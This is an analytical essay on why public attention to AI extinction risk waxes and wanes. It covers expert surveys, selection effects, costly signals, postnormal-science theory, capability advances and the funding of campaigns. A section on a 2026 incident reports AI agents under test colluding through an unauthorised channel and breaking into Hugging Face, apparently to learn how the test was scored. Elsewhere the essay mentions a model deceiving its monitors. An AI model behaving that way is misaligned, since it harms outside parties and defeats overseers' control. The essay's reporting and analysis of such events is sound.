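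Many of the definitions were vague. A large share of the papers tied the loss of control to machines becoming conscious or self-aware, usually without explaining how that would happen. Others moved from AI to artificial general intelligence without clearly defining the latter. Almost none discussed what AI depends on, such as chips, investment and political conditions. The philosopher David Thorstad was an exception, arguing that rapid self-improvement would run into physical limits and that claims of explosive growth need much stronger evidence.

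Bareis and colleagues were particularly wary of numerical estimates. One paper suggested that AI systems built around language models could reduce the probability of an existential catastrophe to about 0.05%. Another put the chance of human-level AI within the next few years at 5% and assumed that such AI would be an existential risk as soon as it existed. The reviewers thought such figures look objective and make the people who use them seem like experts, although nobody can check them. This may be why Hubinger's 10% figure spread so widely.

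This damages much of the academic literature, but it damages the warnings less. The argument about misspecified goals requires only a capable machine that pursues the wrong thing, not a conscious one. The reviewers also included only peer-reviewed papers, leaving out the blogs, books and commentaries that, as they acknowledge, dominate the debate. They did their search almost two years before the incidents that alarmed lab employees in the summer of 2026. Someone who became concerned after watching a model deceive its monitors may have better grounds for concern than the papers do.

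### Who ends up being heard

Even if every warning is sincere and well informed, the warnings that reach the public may give a false idea of what experts think. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, 50 of whom are very alarmed, and one in ten leaves each year, alarmed or not. Of the 100 who leave, the five alarmed ones post warnings and the other 95 leave without posting any. A newspaper reader would learn only of the five and conclude that insiders are very alarmed, although 95% of them are not.

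Selection begins earlier, when people choose their work. Those who think AI could be catastrophic have a strong reason to go into AI safety, so a survey of safety researchers would find a lot of fear, some of which they had before they entered the field. Former OpenAI employees who were worried about safety founded Anthropic, and its staff made up 47% of the names on the first day's copy of the July statement. But selection can also hide worry, because some of the people most afraid of AI refuse to work at a frontier lab. Those who do work at one acquire shares, friends and a career that give them reasons to think AI development is going well.

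Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found that many had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that almost any goal makes self-preservation useful. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Learning the arguments might make them worry more, or people who already worry might be more likely to seek out the arguments. A single survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

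### What a warning costs the person who gives it

A costly signal is an act that is evidence of sincerity because an insincere speaker would lose more than they gained by doing it. The economist Michael Spence developed the idea in 1973 using education. If able people find a degree easier to get, an employer can infer something about applicants' ability from whether they have one, even if the course taught nothing useful.

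Resigning can be a signal of this kind. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, though he expected this to cost him shares worth about $1.7 million, according to The New York Times. OpenAI later said it would not take the shares, but he did not know that when he refused. Publicity is unlikely to be worth that much to a researcher. Others have given up much less by resigning. Hinton was 75 when he left Google and could have retired anyway, although he did have to express regret about part of his life's work. Someone who has sold their shares and has a job waiting at a rival gives up almost nothing by resigning.

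Signing a statement usually takes less sacrifice than resigning. Once Amodei had signed the July statement, an Anthropic employee risked little by signing too, and may even have felt some pressure to do so. Of the 1,134 people who signed on the first day, 267 did so anonymously and could expect neither punishment nor praise. A resignation is good evidence of what one person believes, but the number of signatures shows that the concern is common across several competing companies. The signatories' judgements are not all independent, however, because signatories talk to one another and read the same internal reports.

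Executives who warn of danger in interviews give up the least, and may even profit if the talk impresses investors. Delaying a model is more convincing because it postpones revenue. OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August 2026 because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios, and Anthropic told Mills that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security. Keeping a model private is weaker evidence, because the company may never have meant to sell it. Anthropic said this of its unreleased Model 2, which it described as one of many exploratory versions.

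### Whom the public listens to

Hugo Neri and Fabio Cozman studied how experts affect the perceived risk of AI, using Twitter posts from 2007 to 2018. They found that people who associated AI with risk mostly had existential risk in mind, and that this became common after the last months of 2014. No AI disaster had prompted the change, and Neri and Cozman attributed it to public statements by experts. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) cites their study for the point that such fears may owe more to what experts say than to actual incidents. The term "expert" is used loosely here, since the best-known voices of 2014 were Stephen Hawking, a physicist, and Elon Musk, an entrepreneur.

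The public worries more about AI than the average expert does, so people aren't just adopting the average expert's opinion. Brauner and colleagues gave 119 academic AI experts and 1,110 members of the public short descriptions of things AI might do, drawn from a set of 71 that included AI regarding humans as a threat. The experts saw lower risks and greater benefits overall. People seem to hear mainly from alarmed experts, or to trust them more, or to form their opinions in some other way.

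An experiment could separate these possibilities by giving everyone the same warning and changing only the name attached to it. In 1951 the psychologists Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss did this with other topics, giving students identical articles attributed to trusted or distrusted sources. One article, about whether atomic submarines were feasible, was credited to either the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper Pravda. Over four topics, the trusted sources produced a net change of opinion in 23% of cases and the distrusted ones in about 7%. Four weeks later the difference had vanished, apparently because readers remembered the claim but forgot who had made it.

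Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams found in 1966 that even a convicted criminal could be persuasive when he argued for giving prosecutors more power, which was against his own interest. When he argued for giving them less, he convinced hardly anyone. An AI executive who warns about AI might be more persuasive for the same reason, as long as listeners think the warning is bad for business. Listeners who have heard that such warnings are a way to sell AI would have no reason to be impressed.

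Nobody seems to have published an equivalent experiment on AI extinction, one that attributes the same warning in turn to an academic, an executive, a former employee and a politician. The study of a public event at Harvard measured opinions before and after but did not vary the speaker. Before the event, the audience's average estimate of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment was 50.5%, about three times the average among AI researchers in 2023. The comparison is imperfect because the questions were worded slightly differently and asked more than two years apart, but people who choose to attend a talk on AI risk are probably already worried.

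The warnings have had less effect on politicians. In February 2026, after a series of warnings from insiders, Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) observed that a subject obsessing the business and technology worlds "hardly registers in the White House and Congress". The July statement had more effect on the signatories' own bosses. Sam Altman said that week that he had discussed the need to slow AI down, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing consensus that no company could risk slowing down alone.

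The surveys suggest that attention can rise without researchers becoming more afraid. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar outcome was 5% in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT, and 5% again in the autumn of 2023, after that year's famous letters. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a small change might not show. But researchers' private opinions apparently moved very little while press attention rose sharply. Far more researchers were also publicly expressing views they had previously shared only in surveys.

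## Can rapid change and "postnormal" conditions explain the attention?

Researchers' estimates of the danger from AI barely changed between 2022 and 2023, but the technology changed a great deal. One possible explanation for the attention is that AI changes so quickly that somebody has to decide what to do about it before experts can agree on its effects, so the public joins the argument. This explanation draws on the theories of postnormal science, which is about particular decisions that depend on uncertain research, and postnormal times, which is about modern life as a whole.

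### Postnormal science

The space shuttle Challenger exploded in January 1986, and a reactor at Chernobyl exploded that April. Both accidents humbled experts who thought they had a technology under control. In May, Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz helped write an essay in The Guardian headed "Disasters bring the technological wizards to heel", as Waltner-Toews, Biggeri and colleagues recalled in *Post-Normal Pandemics* (2020).

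*Science for the Post-Normal Age* (Funtowicz and Ravetz, 1993) takes the word "normal" from Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science. Kuhn's normal science is the routine puzzle-solving that researchers do between scientific revolutions. They know which methods to use and seldom argue about values. Funtowicz and Ravetz thought this way of working fails when facts are uncertain, values in dispute, stakes high and decisions urgent. If the sea is going to rise, for instance, governments must start moving people and rebuilding harbours well in advance, without knowing how high the water will come or agreeing on which places to give up.

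They drew a diagram with uncertainty on one axis and the stakes of the decision on the other. Applied science, such as a routine laboratory test of drinking water, is near the corner where both are low. Professional consultancy is further out, and includes the work of surgeons and senior engineers, who have to use their judgement and may reasonably disagree. Postnormal science is the outermost zone. Either high uncertainty or high stakes can put a problem there, so better measurements won't always make it manageable. For example, people with opposed interests can fight over a dam even when engineers understand it well.

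The kind of uncertainty also changes across the diagram. In applied science a number may be inexact, and in consultancy the method that produced it may be unreliable. In the outermost zone researchers are close to ignorance and may not know what their models leave out.

Funtowicz and Ravetz concluded that specialists should share the checking of this sort of research with an "extended peer community" of everyone with a stake in the outcome, which might include residents, lawyers, pressure groups and investigative journalists. Such people can notice things that experts miss. Local citizens, for example, were the first to see a pattern in the vague symptoms of Lyme disease. Funtowicz (2021) stresses that the approach is meant to complement ordinary science, which remains necessary.

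### Postnormal times

Ziauddin Sardar, who edited the journal *Futures*, extended the idea to society as a whole. In *Welcome to postnormal times* (2010), he described a period in which old certainties are dying and new ones have not yet formed. Three forces drive it. Complexity means that problems have too many connected parts to solve separately. Swine flu, for instance, involved factory farming, cheap meat and air travel as well as medicine. Contradictions are demands that people can't reconcile, like those of the many factions in Syria's civil war. Chaos means that in a tightly networked world a small event can have enormous effects. Sardar's examples include a computer virus, a strike and "a single resignation".

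*Postnormal Times Revisited* (Sardar, 2015) added three kinds of ignorance. The first is ignorance of much of a complex world, including other cultures. The second concerns questions that can only be answered in the future. Whether a superintelligent machine would resist being switched off is one such question. The third is the "Unthought", which people miss because their training or assumptions stop them from looking.

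Sardar's most useful case for a study of attention is from September 2010, when Terry Jones, the pastor of a tiny church in Florida, threatened to burn the Qur'an. The threat became world news because television channels around the world kept repeating it. Protesters burned embassies and people died, which led to still more coverage. Hillary Clinton, then US secretary of state, called it regrettable that such a small congregation had received so much attention.

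The introduction to *The Postnormal Times Reader* (Sardar, Miah and Jordan, 2024) applies the theory to AI. It calls ChatGPT "distinctively postnormal" and mentions that superintelligence could threaten human survival, in a long list that includes Covid-19, inflation and insects on restaurant menus. The originators of postnormal science claimed much less. One of them, interviewed for the Great Transition Initiative's *Democratizing Science*, said only that "sometimes there are situations" of this sort.

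### Does AI meet the four conditions?

Maciej Kuziemski thought so in 2018, well before ChatGPT. In *A Precautionary Approach to Artificial Intelligence*, published by Project Syndicate, he called AI "a perfect example" of a postnormal puzzle. He divided scholars into "singularitarians", who saw an existential threat but thought the benefits outweighed it, and "presentists", who worried about fairness and jobs. He found neither group's research convincing. Forecasts of how many jobs AI would destroy ranged from 1.8 million to two billion.

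The facts about extinction are at least as uncertain as the facts about jobs. Bareis and colleagues call it "highly contested" whether AI could escape human control at all. A larger sample would not reduce this disagreement the way it reduces measurement error. LeCun and Hinton, for instance, disagree about what the same research implies for machines that don't exist yet. Funtowicz and Ravetz placed this kind of uncertainty at the border with ignorance.

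Values are also in dispute, and would be even if everyone agreed on the facts. People disagree about how much weight to give future generations, whom Funtowicz and Ravetz list among the new stakeholders in such decisions. They also disagree about whether to treat a technology as safe until it is proven dangerous, or as dangerous until it is proven safe. Some want faster AI development for the patients it might save, while others want it slowed because of the people it might kill.

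The stakes are harder to judge, because extinction is at stake only if the danger is real, which is disputed. But Funtowicz and Ravetz used "stakes" to mean all the costs, benefits and commitments of everyone involved. These include hundreds of billions of dollars and a great many jobs, so even someone who dismisses the extinction risk should accept that the stakes are high.

Of the postnormal conditions, urgency probably fits AI least well. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, defend the view that AI resembles earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity, whose effects took decades to spread. By "normal" they don't mean mundane or predictable, so they can accept that the facts are uncertain while denying that governments must act at once on superintelligence. The urgency also depends partly on the AI companies, since some decisions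 could wait if they all slowed down.

### From an unsettled question to a public one

Funtowicz and Ravetz mainly recommended a better way to handle difficult problems. Their account also implies something about news coverage, though they were not trying to explain it.

On normal questions, specialists argue in journals until most of them agree, and the public hears only the result, if anything. When uncertainty is deep, they keep arguing. In a discussion published by the International Science Council, Daniel Sarewitz describes "a profusion of truths", in which different studies reach different results and people on each side use those that suit their values. Officials still have to make a decision, and because they can't say that the science settled it, they have to defend it partly on the basis of values, over which scientists have no special authority. People who will bear the consequences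 then demand a say, and journalists and campaigners start checking the experts' claims.

Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues (2012), in *What do I make of your Latinorum?*, observed that when people dispute a policy in the media, the certainty attached to the evidence becomes a partisan matter along with the evidence itself. Supporters of a law on AI will stress, accurately, that experts can't rule out catastrophe, while opponents will stress, just as accurately, that experts can't demonstrate it. Social media has made it easier to join these disputes. *The fallacy of evidence based policy* (2016) reports that Funtowicz and Ravetz compared social media's effect on the extended peer community to the effect of printing on the Reformation.

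If this account is right, people without technical training should be prominent in the debate, and much of it should be about values and uncertainty. Both are true of the debate about AI extinction. Religious leaders and artists signed the Future of Life Institute's petition, and people who have never trained a neural network argue about whether 10% is a sensible estimate of the risk. Academic journals have changed less. In a summary of the 81-paper review, Human-IST (2026), a research institute in Fribourg, complains that computer scientists and some analytic philosophers dominate the papers, while critics seem to publish elsewhere. Those other publications are a likely place to find some of Sardar's Unthought.

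Attention should also fade if experts come to agree. Funtowicz and Ravetz give the example of lead in petrol, where people agreed that the hazard was unacceptable before the evidence was conclusive. They also describe "yo-yo risks", such as dioxin, which experts rate as more serious, then less, then more again. Neither example matches AI very well, because experts have neither converged on a view of its risk nor repeatedly raised and lowered their ratings together.

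The account is also too general to explain why the public noticed this particular dispute. Research that makes viruses more dangerous seems to meet all four conditions, yet it seldom stays on front pages for long. Postnormal conditions can explain why outsiders feel entitled to argue about AI, but not why so many of them want to.

### Big bang, low bar

The philosopher Huw Price, a former academic director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, thinks people should pay attention to a danger that experts can't confirm if the possible harm is great enough. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), he argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it.

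Emergency room doctors already follow this rule. They test many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because missing a real one is much worse than running an unnecessary test. Criminal courts make the opposite choice and let some guilty people go, because they most want to avoid convicting an innocent person. In both cases, who has to prove what depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

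Price's main example is the Challenger disaster. Engineers had warned for months that rubber seals in the booster rockets might fail, and the day before the launch they argued for hours that it was too cold to fly. A NASA official said he was "appalled" by their recommendation. The shuttle exploded the next day, killing all seven people on board. NASA's managers had aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while engineers put the risk at about one in 100.

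For AI, Price suggests starting with the safety of commercial aviation, roughly one serious accident in every ten million flights, and treats even that as a very crude upper limit. Even a one-in-ten-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to an average of 800 deaths, compared with 0.07 for each shuttle launch with seven people on board, at the engineers' estimate. By this measure, the AI risk would be more than 11,000 times as large, without counting anyone not yet born.

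Price responded to a 2023 *Nature* editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". He accepted that major figures in the field disagree, but said the two sides do not have the same burden of proof. He argued that anyone who sets the risk aside must be almost certain it is negligible, and that the editors could not have had the expertise to be that certain. He also saw no reason to choose between present and future harms.

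A familiar objection to this way of thinking, known as Pascal's mugging, is that if a big enough disaster makes a tiny probability matter, anyone can demand attention by inventing a bigger disaster. Price accepts that this is a fair point in general but replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

That reply depends on the quality of the numbers. Funtowicz and Ravetz devised a notation called NUSAP to stop people from trusting a figure more than they should. It records a numeral, its unit, its spread, an assessment of its reliability, and a "pedigree" describing how someone produced it. For the usual survey figure for AI extinction, the numeral would be 5 and the unit per cent. The spread would be huge, since published estimates of catastrophe run from under 0.01% to 99.9%. The assessment would have to include the fact that most of the researchers invited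 did not reply. The pedigree would be poor. Saltelli and colleagues describe a scale for a number's empirical basis, from direct measurement of a large sample down to "crude speculation", and an opinion about an event with no precedent belongs near the bottom. However, a poor pedigree doesn't make the true probability small, and Price needs only a reasonable doubt that the probability is below his bar.

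His rule also does not specify what taking the risk seriously should involve. An investigation wastes little money if the alarm turns out to be false. Stopping AI development could mean giving up a great deal, including some of the medical advances its supporters hope for, so it would need better evidence.

The rule justifies attention, but it explains attention only if people follow it. Some officials who plan for unlikely disasters probably do. If the public did, interest in extinction from AI would hardly vary from year to year. Researchers' typical estimate of 5% is half a million times one in ten million, so a fall to 4% or a rise to 10% would not change whether the subject deserved attention. By Price's standard, people had as much reason to talk about extinction from AI in 2024 as in 2023.

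### The trouble with a permanent condition

The same difficulty affects both postnormal theories. Funtowicz and Ravetz wrote in 1993, Sardar announced in 2010 that the world had entered postnormal times, and Kuziemski applied the word to AI in 2018. Since then, attention to AI extinction has surged, faded and surged much higher. A condition that held throughout can't explain why attention rose and fell.

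Sardar did write in 2015, in answer to critics, that postnormality affects some countries and systems more than others, depending on how networked they are. That might help to explain why AI extinction gets more attention in California than in a village without reliable electricity, but not a change in attention within California between May 2023 and May 2024. The concept of chaos doesn't help much either. Sardar was right that a single resignation can have enormous effects, but other safety researchers had resigned before Coxon with far less effect, and the theory doesn't explain the difference.

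Fergnani (2023), in *Explaining and critiquing the postnormal*, regards postnormal science as both a description of how policy research has changed and a recommendation about how to respond. He thinks this theory can be kept with some further qualifications. He finds the theory of postnormal times "particularly problematic" because it mixes a description of social change with an expression of how that change makes people feel. He warns that anyone who adopts either theory without scrutiny risks turning it into an ideology.

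This criticism matters here because the explanation may be close to circular. If "postnormal times" is partly a name for the feeling that nothing makes sense any more, it can't also be the cause of people feeling that way about AI.

Postnormal science might explain the attention better, because urgency comes and goes, but urgency may not be enough to interest the wider public. A bill, a summit or a product launch can suddenly force a decision. In the summer of 2024, California's legislators were deciding on SB 1047, the catastrophic-risk bill. Companies, researchers and campaigners who already followed the subject fought hard over it, as one would expect from the theory, but the wider public seems to have taken little notice.

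### Do advances trigger attention?

A narrower explanation is that people notice the risk of extinction from AI when AI does something new. This is much easier to check than a claim about a whole era, because advances have dates.

| Advance or incident | Date | Attention to AI extinction afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, a neural network, wins an image-recognition contest | 2012 | No wave until 2014 |
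| AlphaGo beats the Go champion Lee Sedol | March 2016 | No known jump; coverage turned up from about 2017 |
| OpenAI releases GPT-3 | Mid-2020 | No known wave |
| OpenAI releases ChatGPT, then GPT-4 | November 2022, March 2023 | Wave in spring 2023 |
| OpenAI's o3 lifts the best score on FrontierMath from 2% to 24% | December 2024 | Lull continued |
| Large gains on tests of computer use and hacking | During 2025 | Perhaps a small recovery |
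| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | July 2026 | Employees' letter that month, highest peak in September |

Spring 2023 fits this explanation best. Eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published its letter calling for a pause in training more powerful systems. The September 2026 wave also followed a dramatic event, though by about two months. But most of the advances in the table led to no obvious wave of attention, and the 2014 wave began with a film and a book rather than a technical advance.

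AI companies now announce impressive advances so often that almost any surge of interest will come soon after one. Counting how many advances led to a surge is therefore more informative than checking whether an advance came before each surge.

The lull in attention is the strongest evidence against the claim. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports scores on several tests that companies use to measure their models. The best score on OSWorld, a set of simple computer tasks, rose from 24.5% to 72.6% in a year. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, the best score rose from 2% before o3 to 40.7%. If attention simply followed capability, 2025 should have been a year of intense public argument about extinction, but the subject was still fairly quiet in early 2026.

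### Surprise

Attention might depend less on how capable AI is than on how far it exceeds expectations. The blog Planned Obsolescence concluded that AI exceeded most experts' expectations in 2022 and 2023, and that media reports of astonishment at ChatGPT were fair. By contrast, Epoch AI found that the median forecasts for 2025 were mostly good. Forecasters expected a score of 40% on FrontierMath, almost exactly the actual result. The exception was Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

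On these figures, the years that surprised forecasters were also the years when public attention surged. Forecasters did not find 2025 very surprising, and it did not draw much attention. The one big surprise that year was in hacking, the skill used in the most alarming incident of 2026.

Other evidence complicates this pattern. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with AI progress over the 18 months up to October 2026. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd thinks anyone who expected their six-month forecasts to take six to 18 months would have predicted well.

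Todd's forecasts were also too slow, although critics accused him of repeating company hype. He had expected a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but models passed that in 2025 and had reached 94% by September 2026. Another forecaster, whose predictions were scored in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), underestimated how soon AI could play a difficult video game as well as a typical ten-year-old. One model finished Pokémon Red in May after about 112,000 steps, and another finished a similar game in June after about 50 hours of play.

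Todd and Epoch AI scored different people over different periods, so they contradict each other less than it might seem. But if Todd is right that nearly everyone was too slow throughout those 18 months, surprise alone can't explain the attention, since AI extinction drew fairly little of it for most of that time.

Forecasters and the public may also be surprised by different things. Hardly anyone outside the field follows FrontierMath, while millions of people could try ChatGPT in its first weeks. Many people probably judge progress by each company's best-known product. In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor addressed readers who had moved towards their view because they were disappointed with OpenAI's GPT-5, although test scores were still rising. It would be better to compare public attention with public surprise, but nobody seems to have measured that surprise over the whole period.

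### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 incident was alarming even without a benchmark. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, in separate and supposedly isolated environments. About 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorised message board and together spent days breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts a website for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that they seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. The agents cooperated, without permission, against the interests of people who had no part in the test, though this was very far from an attempt to seize power.

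The investigation illustrates postnormal science well, including its difficulties. Funtowicz and Ravetz foresaw that the facts behind a policy dispute might be a company's private property, and that outsiders would then have to fight for access. Three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI could redact their report, though they said it had removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outside researchers to be able to find out which safeguards were active, whether the agents tried to deceive people, and whether particular training runs caused the behaviour. That would still extend the peer community only slightly, since the investigators would themselves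 be specialists.

One of the three, an investigator who studies dangerous AI for a living, had not expected the Hugging Face attack. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, the investigator called it "a major warning shot" and wrote that it might be the last one.

The dates suggest that the incident contributed to the September peak but was not enough to cause it alone. Greenblatt (2026), another of the investigators, dates the incident to 7 to 13 July. The employees' letter came out on 28 July and METR's report on 26 August, but the largest surge came only after Coxon's resignation in September. If the break-in had been enough, the peak should have come in July, or at the latest when METR described what the agents had done.

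Rapid change gave people who warn about AI real examples to cite. In 2014 Stephen Hawking had to use a film to illustrate the danger. In 2023 people could point to a chatbot that wrote fluently and sometimes behaved strangely, and in September 2026 Coxon could cite the break-in. An incident can affect attention long after it leaves the news, because it makes the next warning easier to believe.

This makes delayed effects plausible but the explanation harder to test. If an advance can take two months or two years to have its effect, anyone can connect every wave of attention to some advance. A fair test would set a time limit beforehand. With a limit of three months, GPT-4 and the Hugging Face break-in pass, while AlexNet, AlphaGo, GPT-3 and o3 do not.

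Progress might instead determine how much attention AI risk can get once something else triggers it. Each of the three great waves of attention seems to have been larger than the one before, and AI was more capable each time. But with only three waves, anything else that grew between 2014 and 2026 would fit this pattern just as well, including the number of people who use AI, the money invested in it and the number of researchers willing to speak in public.

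## What part do campaign groups and their funders play?

Advances in AI gave worried researchers examples to cite, but turning their worry into letters, petitions and advertisements took organisations with donors and paid staff. The Future of Life Institute organised the 2023 pause letter, and the Center for AI Safety organised that year's extinction statement. Since 2025, parts of the AI industry have paid for a large opposing campaign. But donors often give to causes that are already in the news, so funding can be a result of public attention as well as a cause.

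### Who pays for the warnings?

Much of the money comes from a few technology fortunes. The Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, fund Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Redwood Research, which helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, has a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). The Future of Life Institute received more than half a billion dollars in cryptocurrency in 2021, Freethink reports.

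In February 2026 the Future of Life Institute started Protect What's Human, a campaign for AI regulation. Hardin (2026), in *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*, said the institute could spend up to $8 million on it, starting in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. About 30 million people live in those states, so even if the institute spent the full amount there, that would be about 27 cents per person.

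Some donors pay for journalism. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, launched in 2022, pays early-career reporters to spend several months in newsrooms such as Time, Bloomberg and The Verge. Its funders include Coefficient Giving and the Future of Life Institute. Tarbell also gives grants of $1,000 to $15,000 for individual stories, and planned to award $350,000 in 2025, according to Manifund's fundraising page *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*. The Future of Life Institute's grant record, *Tarbell* (2025), lists $150,000 for this grant programme, to support reporting on "current & future harms from AI". Paying for stories about harms affects which subjects reporters cover, even if the donor has no say over what they write.

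In late 2025 NBC News reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against nonprofits that criticised it. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) describes how OpenAI complained to NBC that the reporter had been paid by Tarbell, which was partly funded by the Future of Life Institute, a group mentioned in the story. NBC added a note disclosing the connection. Tarbell says it never directs coverage, and Tani found that its fellows had written some positive stories about AI and some critical of both OpenAI and Anthropic. He still advised editors to think twice about hosting reporters paid by an outside group with a point of view. His own employer, Semafor, had briefly hosted a Tarbell fellow. OpenAI had a fair point about disclosure, but its complaint was about who had paid for the story rather than what the story reported.

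### Who pays for the opposition?

The largest opposing group is Leading the Future, a network of super PACs. These American political committees can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future started in August 2025 with about $100 million and wants light AI regulation under a single national law. Its biggest donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

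Some of its spending is hard to trace. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), summarising an investigation by The Intercept, reports that the network sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

AI companies also give money to newsrooms. In October 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft backed a $10 million programme at the Lenfest Institute, which supports local news. Each company gave $2.5 million in cash and $2.5 million in software and credits, according to ProPublica, which later joined the programme. Nieman Lab's *The Lenfest Institute launches $10 million AI news program for big-city dailies* (2024) notes that OpenAI had already announced a $5 million partnership with the American Journalism Project in 2023. This money helps newspapers use AI rather than report on it, so it bears less directly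 on coverage than Tarbell's does. But an editor who relies on it has some reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI. Readers should know about both kinds of funding.

Some industry money supports the campaign for stricter AI rules. Public First, which wants such rules and is the main rival to Leading the Future, gets much of its money from Anthropic. Gage (2026) reports in *The AI Factions* that the company gave $40 million to a nonprofit in the network. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from using its donations for elections, but the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to the super PACs.

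Anthropic's stock market listing could produce far more funding. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that the company has pledged 5% of its shares to charity and that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their stakes. If part of that goes to AI safety groups, their budgets will depend on the share price of a company whose products they warn about.

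### Weiss-Blatt's critique

In the Freethink article, communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt calls the 2023 coverage "mass hysteria". She argues that journalists repeated warnings of extinction without telling readers about the two overlapping movements behind them, the rationality movement and effective altruism. The rationality movement grew up around the forum LessWrong and the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky. Effective altruists try to direct charity to wherever it does the most good, and some of them reason that even a small chance of extinction justifies spending a great deal of money to prevent it. Weiss-Blatt attributes the spread of hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk from AI to three donors: Moskovitz, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran a cryptocurrency exchange and later went to prison for fraud.

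Some insiders agree with her about the movements' influence. She quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, as writing in 2024 that the site's ideas had heavily influenced the leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. That influence would help explain why executives, researchers and campaigners often use the same arguments and vocabulary.

But influence through ideas is different from influence through money. Executives who read a forum in their spare time were persuaded without a grant, and donors usually choose people who already agree with them. Philanthropy can't easily explain why Geoffrey Hinton, who was paid by Google, became alarmed, though it may explain why an organisation had a statement ready for him to sign a few weeks after he left.

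Weiss-Blatt wants reporters to ask who is giving a warning, what ideas shaped it and "Who underwrites their work?" These good questions also apply to her. Her article is made up of extracts from a forthcoming book on the subject, and she does not say in the article who paid for her research. She also takes a side, writing that "the AI optimists build" while their opponents try to stop them. None of this settles whether she is right, just as the answers to her questions would not settle whether a warning is right.

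### Did the money come before the attention?

| Date | Spending or campaign | Attention to AI extinction at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Future of Life Institute receives over $500 million | No known wave |
| 2022 | Tarbell starts | No known wave |
| August 2025 | Leading the Future starts with about $100 million | Perhaps a small recovery |
| February 2026 | Protect What's Human, up to $8 million | Lull |
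| October 2026 | $10 million for AI journalism | Just after the highest peak |
| November 2026 | Nonprofits sue AI companies | Two months after the peak |

Funding for warnings about AI came well before the wave of attention in 2023, so it could have contributed. Most clearly, it helped campaigners act quickly. The Future of Life Institute published its pause letter within days of GPT-4's release, which would have been difficult for worried professors with no staff. But most of the organisations, and much of their money, were still there in 2024, when attention fell. The funding seems to pay for people who can make use of events, but it doesn't seem to determine when those events happen.

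The spending in early 2026 had no obvious quick effect on attention to extinction risk. In March, a month after Protect What's Human began, a podcast episode was about why people had stopped talking about the AI apocalypse. In April, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who work on AI safety, in which the public ranked existential risk lowest among possible concerns about AI, below job losses and the effect on human relationships.

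Weiss-Blatt noticed that campaigners had also begun replacing "extinction" with terms such as "national security". The Pro-Human AI Coalition is an alliance of more than 50 organisations whose co-founders include Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute. It promises AI that is "safe, democratized, and fair", and plans campaigns with messages that have moved people to act. Such spending may draw attention to AI regulation without drawing much to extinction, and adding up the budgets would not show the difference.

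Some of the money clearly followed the September peak. In early October, a Silicon Valley nonprofit close to the AI safety movement said it would spend $10 million on journalism about AI (Tani 2026, *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*). Opposition money did not rise in the same way. Leading the Future reported no new donations for the quarter that ended in September (Hashim and Irwin 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*).

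### The 2026 elections

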